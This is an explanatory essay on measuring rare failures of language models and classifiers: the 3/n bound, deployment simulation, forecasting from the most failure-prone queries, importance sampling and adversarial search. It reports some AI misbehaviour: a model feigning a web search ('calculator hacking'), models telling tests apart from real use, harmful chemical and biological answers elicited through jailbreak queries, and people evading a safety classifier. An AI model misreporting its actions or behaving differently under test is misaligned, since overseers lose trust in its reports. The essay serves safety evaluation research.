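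But Vendrow and colleagues also found real model failures that the bad labels had hidden. When asked which of two events in a text happened second, three of the models named the first event more than 85% of the time. The models were current in January 2025 and are now out of date. Because average scores were high, people had treated the remaining errors as flaws in the benchmarks, but some were systematic failures on a recognisable kind of question.

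The worst share of a test set is small enough to check by hand. In a test of 1,000 questions, the worst 5% is 50 questions, which a person can review in a few hours if the subject is one people can judge. Checking only apparent mistakes makes a model look slightly too good, because it misses wrong answers that were marked correct because they matched a wrong label.

Developers can game a worst-share score, just as they can an average. In the software example, a student that is right on 60% of both common and rare inputs would have a recovery of 0.40 on the worst 1%, compared with −0.60 for the original student. But it would be less accurate overall than its supervisor, with a PGR of about −0.48. Abhishek and colleagues warn that a model may also get a low harm score by refusing to answer. A developer could also try different attributes and shares until the result looked good. This is harder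 if evaluators choose the attributes and several shares before training starts, and report all three models' errors on each share alongside the average.

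## Failures too rare to appear in a test set

A student that makes no mistakes on a test of 10,000 inputs has a worst-share error of zero, whichever share evaluators choose. It may still fail in use, because a failure that happens once in 50,000 decisions has only about an 18% chance of appearing in 10,000 tests. Where one failure can do irreversible harm, developers need to know how much risk remains after a test with no mistakes.

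### What a clean test rules out

If a model fails on each input with probability p, the chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. That chance drops below 5% once p is above about 3/n. After n tests without a failure, evaluators can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/n. For 10,000 tests this limit is 0.03%, or 300 failures per million decisions. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure.

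The limit on the failure rate is much looser for rare kinds of input. In the software example, 10,000 test inputs include only about 100 changes to the password code, so even if the model passes every test, its failure rate on those changes could be as high as 3%. The tests also have to be independent. If the 10,000 inputs are 100 problems with 100 variations each, and the model treats all the variations of a problem alike, the evaluators have in effect run only 100 tests.

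The rule also holds only if deployment resembles the test. OpenAI has tried to make testing more like deployment. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. AI graders then looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Most of the predicted rates were within a factor of two to five of the rates after release.

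The simulation's largest error for GPT-5.4 was in predicting "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of this error came from technical differences between the simulation and the real service, not from changes in what people asked.

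Models may also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into tests and real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from traditional evaluations as tests, compared with about 5% of real ones. Its rate for simulated conversations was much closer to the rate for real ones. But even a perfect simulation can miss rare failures. If a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has only about a 10% chance of including it.

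### Extrapolating from the most failure-prone queries

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) learn more from a small sample by measuring how close each query comes to causing a failure. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same query may produce a refusal 999 times and dangerous instructions the next time. The elicitation probability of a query is the chance that a single answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Two queries that have produced only safe answers can still have very different elicitation probabilities.

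The method has three steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability of every query in a small sample.
2. Take the ten highest values and fit a line to show how the highest probability grows with the number of queries.
3. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in deployment.

The relationship is a straight line only when −log(−log q) is plotted against log n, where q is the highest elicitation probability expected among n queries. Each tenfold increase in n therefore shrinks the size of q's exponent by the same proportion. Suppose the highest probability is 10⁻⁶ among 100 queries and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000, so that the exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. It should shrink by another third, to about 2.7, among 10,000 queries, and then to about 1.8 among 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries would then succeed about once in 60 attempts, compared with once in 10,000 for the worst of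 the 1,000.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the highest values in large samples, gives the reason to expect such a line. Under fairly general conditions, those values follow one of three patterns, and the method assumes a particular one.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on attempts to get information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances from Claude models released in 2024. They used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of sample sizes, the figure was 72%. Typical queries were a poor guide to the worst ones. A simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries in the sample underestimated the worst case 72% of the time, while the method based on the ten highest values did so 34% of the time.

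Risk can also build up without any query being especially dangerous, because many small chances of a harmful answer add up.

With only ten data points, a forecast depends heavily on which queries are in the sample. The experiments never extrapolated to more than 1,000 times the size of the sample, whereas popular models handle billions of queries a day. They also didn't test what happens when users start asking different kinds of questions. To save computation, most of them measured the probability of one harmful sentence or keyword, which misses the many other ways to give the same information.

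### Estimating the rate directly

Evaluators who suspect where the failures are can use importance sampling, which means testing more inputs of that kind and then weighting the results to correct for it. In the software example, they might run 5,000 tests on password changes and 5,000 on routine ones. Password changes would then make up 50% of the test instead of 1%, so each failure on them counts as one fiftieth of a failure. Five such failures among the 10,000 tests would give an estimated overall rate of 5 × 0.02 / 10,000, or one in 100,000. An ordinary test of the same size would probably have found none.

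This works only if the evaluators concentrate their testing where the failures occur. Even if they find no failures among the 5,000 routine changes, the failure rate for routine changes could still be as high as 0.06%, which is 60 times the overall estimate.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared importance sampling with activation extrapolation on small language models with one to four layers. A "failure" meant that the model chose one particular word or word fragment as its next output. The true probabilities ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. Their version of importance sampling searches for inputs that lead to the chosen output, then corrects for how unlikely those inputs are.

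Activation extrapolation estimates the probability of a rare output without having to find an input that produces it. One version records the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs and splits each record into a part that favours the rare output and a remainder. It then combines parts from different records, so 1,000 records yield a million combinations. The estimate is the share of combinations that would produce the rare output. Wu and Hilton found importance sampling more accurate than activation extrapolation, and both methods outperformed ordinary sampling.

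Parulekar and Liu (2026) complicate this ranking in a follow-up, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. They point out that for the rarest outputs, importance sampling often finds no suitable input and returns an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted the estimates before scoring them, using true probabilities that nobody would have in practice. Activation extrapolation avoids zeros but tends to overestimate, because it treats the two parts of each record as independent when they may not be.

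Parulekar and Liu's method breaks a rare event into stages. A probability of one in a million, for example, is the product of six stages with a probability of one in ten each. At each stage, the method keeps the samples of internal activity that come closest to the rare output and generates new ones like them for the next stage. It was often more accurate than activation extrapolation when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates counted as much worse, activation extrapolation could score better because it tends to overestimate. A developer worried about catastrophes might reasonably prefer that bias.

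More recent studies have tested larger models. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, also work in stages but need only a model's answers, not its internal activity. They used as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce extremely long answers. The prompts came from an artificial distribution built from another model's vocabulary, so Eshra and colleagues warn against reading the results as failure rates in real use.

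*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) applies importance sampling to a model's answers instead of its inputs. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it gave its single most likely answer to each. When it answered each request 10,000 times with some randomness, it complied at least once with 74% of them. To estimate such rates with less computation, the researchers altered the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers much more often. A harmful answer that is 1,000 times as likely from the unsafe version as from the original counts as one thousandth of a failure.

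The method took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. But an estimate for one wording may be badly wrong for another. For another model, Phi-4, rephrasing one request raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. The method also requires access to the model's weights.

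*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) describes a way to test models that almost always answer correctly. The method learns which inputs are prone to failure and concentrates testing there. It estimated error rates between 0.01% and 0.1% with a relative standard error of about 1%. Ordinary sampling would need about 100 million tests to measure a rate of 0.01% that precisely.

The Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton did their work, has since turned to simpler networks. Its *Competing with sampling* describes outperforming random sampling as a more concrete goal than the center's earlier ones. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) calculate how a network's weights transform a whole distribution of inputs, layer by layer, without running the network on any individual input. Using about as much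 computation as 5,700 samples require, they estimated probabilities of around two in a million with an error of less than 30%. Sampling with the same amount of computation can't measure probabilities much lower than one in 5,700.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues hope that developers will eventually use such estimates to train a model to avoid dangerous events that never occurred in its training data. So far the method has good guarantees only for networks with random weights. The method doesn't account for the structure that a network gains in training, and extending it to trained networks is an open problem.

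### Searching for failures on purpose

Evaluators can also set out to make a model fail and measure how hard that is. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) did this in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, following a project proposal by Christiano. They trained a classifier to block any of a language model's story continuations in which a character was injured. Injuries stood in for catastrophes, partly because people can recognise an injury without special training.

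The researchers paid contractors to write passages that described an injury but which the classifier accepted as safe. They added these passages to the training data and retrained the classifier. In later rounds, they used automatic paraphrases of the successful passages, and a tool that showed contractors which words most affected the classifier's output and suggested replacements.

| | Before adversarial training | After adversarial training |
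|---|---|---|
| Injuries missed in an ordinary test | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Average time to find a failure without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

The ordinary test showed no detectable difference between the two classifiers, even though people labeled about 100,000 passages for it. But the time needed to find a failure roughly doubled, which is evidence that the classifier had become more robust to this kind of attack. Both classifiers were also very strict, blocking about a quarter of harmless continuations.

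The time it takes to find a failure depends on the searchers as well as the model. With the tool, contractors broke the improved classifier in 26 minutes, not much longer than they had taken to break the original without it. Members of the research team, who used different tactics, found more blatant failures than the contractors did. Someone who relied on the contractors alone would have overestimated the classifier's reliability.

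Later researchers have automated much of the searching, as in the Petri audits in the study by Chen and colleagues. Jones and colleagues used their forecasts to plan automated searches. With a fixed budget, a developer can buy many queries from a cheap model or fewer from a better one. The forecasts picked the more successful option in 63% of 223 cases, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. When the two options differed by a factor of more than 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. Some researchers propose judging oversight methods similarly, by how well they withstand a team trying to make them fail.

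### Estimates, failed searches and guarantees

An estimated failure rate applies to a particular mix of inputs, and the rate may change if the mix does. An estimate of zero doesn't mean that failure is impossible. The bound from the 3/n rule also applies only to the mix tested, and it can be wrong even when the rule's assumptions hold, because a model whose true failure rate is 3/n will pass all n tests about one time in 20.

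When a search finds no failures, evaluators learn only that the people or programs searching didn't find one with the tools and time they had. They can't turn this into a failure rate without knowing how likely the search was to find a failure if one existed. A successful search proves that failures exist, but the input it finds may be so unusual that no user would send it.

A guarantee would have to cover every input in a stated set, including inputs nobody has tried. Ziegler and colleagues had no proof of an upper limit on their classifier's failures, and they suggest mathematical techniques for proving such limits as future work. A proof also requires an exact definition of failure, which nobody has for unsafe software.

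### What a weak-to-strong test would need

None of these experiments trained a strong student on a weaker model's labels. The closest is a side experiment by Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, in which a small network learned to imitate a larger random one, the reverse of weak-to-strong training. Still, several of the methods would suit the usual weak-to-strong tasks, because the student gives a probability for each answer and the researchers have an answer key.

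To extrapolate, evaluators could measure how close the student is to failing by the probability it gives to the wrong answer. They would need correct labels only for the small sample. But this method could miss systematic errors. Suppose the student fails on one isolated kind of input that makes up one in 100,000. A sample of 1,000 inputs has only a 1% chance of including any, and the ten riskiest inputs in the sample may have nothing in common with it. Extrapolating from those ten would then predict how extreme ordinary mistakes could become, but miss the isolated failure.

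Evaluators could use the supervisor's confidence to guide importance sampling. They could use half of their correct labels on the supervisor's blind spots, even if those make up only 2% of the inputs, and reduce the weight of any failures they find there. But this would not help them locate inputs on which the supervisor is confidently wrong. They could find those only by chance among the other inputs, where the 3/n limit still applies.

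All of the methods require a way to recognise a failure. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) separates what counts as a failure from how anyone observes it. A hidden flaw in a program, for example, is not visible to everyone the way the result of a coin toss is. The Alignment Research Center's long-term plan is to train a model until its estimated rate of catastrophic behaviour is acceptably small. The center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* explains that this requires a mathematically well-defined function to score the model's outputs, though the function may be too slow to use in practice.

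The upper limit given by the 3/n rule rises if the judge misses failures. If the judge recognises only one failure in ten, 10,000 tests with no detected failures allow a true failure rate of up to 0.3% instead of 0.03%. If it recognises none of the failures in a supervisor's blind spots, the tests put no limit on the failure rate there, however many the evaluators run. A judge trained on the same weak labels as the student might come close to this, because it could share the student's systematic errors.

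False alarms matter just as much, because when failures are very rare, even a fairly accurate judge flags far more good decisions than bad ones. The estimated failure rate will then mostly reflect the judge's mistakes. People could review the flagged decisions, but only if they can judge them themselves.

People who search for rare failures also need a reliable judge. Ziegler and colleagues assume that overseers can recognise a catastrophe in any new example during training, an ability that a weak supervisor lacks. Angell and colleagues, who use AI judges, warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could do harm that such judges miss. Searchers can partly avoid the problem by creating inputs whose answers they already know, for example by planting a flaw in safe software, but this covers only the kinds of flaw that people know how to plant.

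Researchers could measure how much the judge matters by running each method twice on a task with known answers, once with the weak supervisor as the judge and once with the answer key. The failures that appear only in the second run would be those a human supervisor in the same position would miss. Researchers could make the same comparison with people on tasks that experts can judge but non-experts can't, which Bowkis and colleagues recommend for such experiments.
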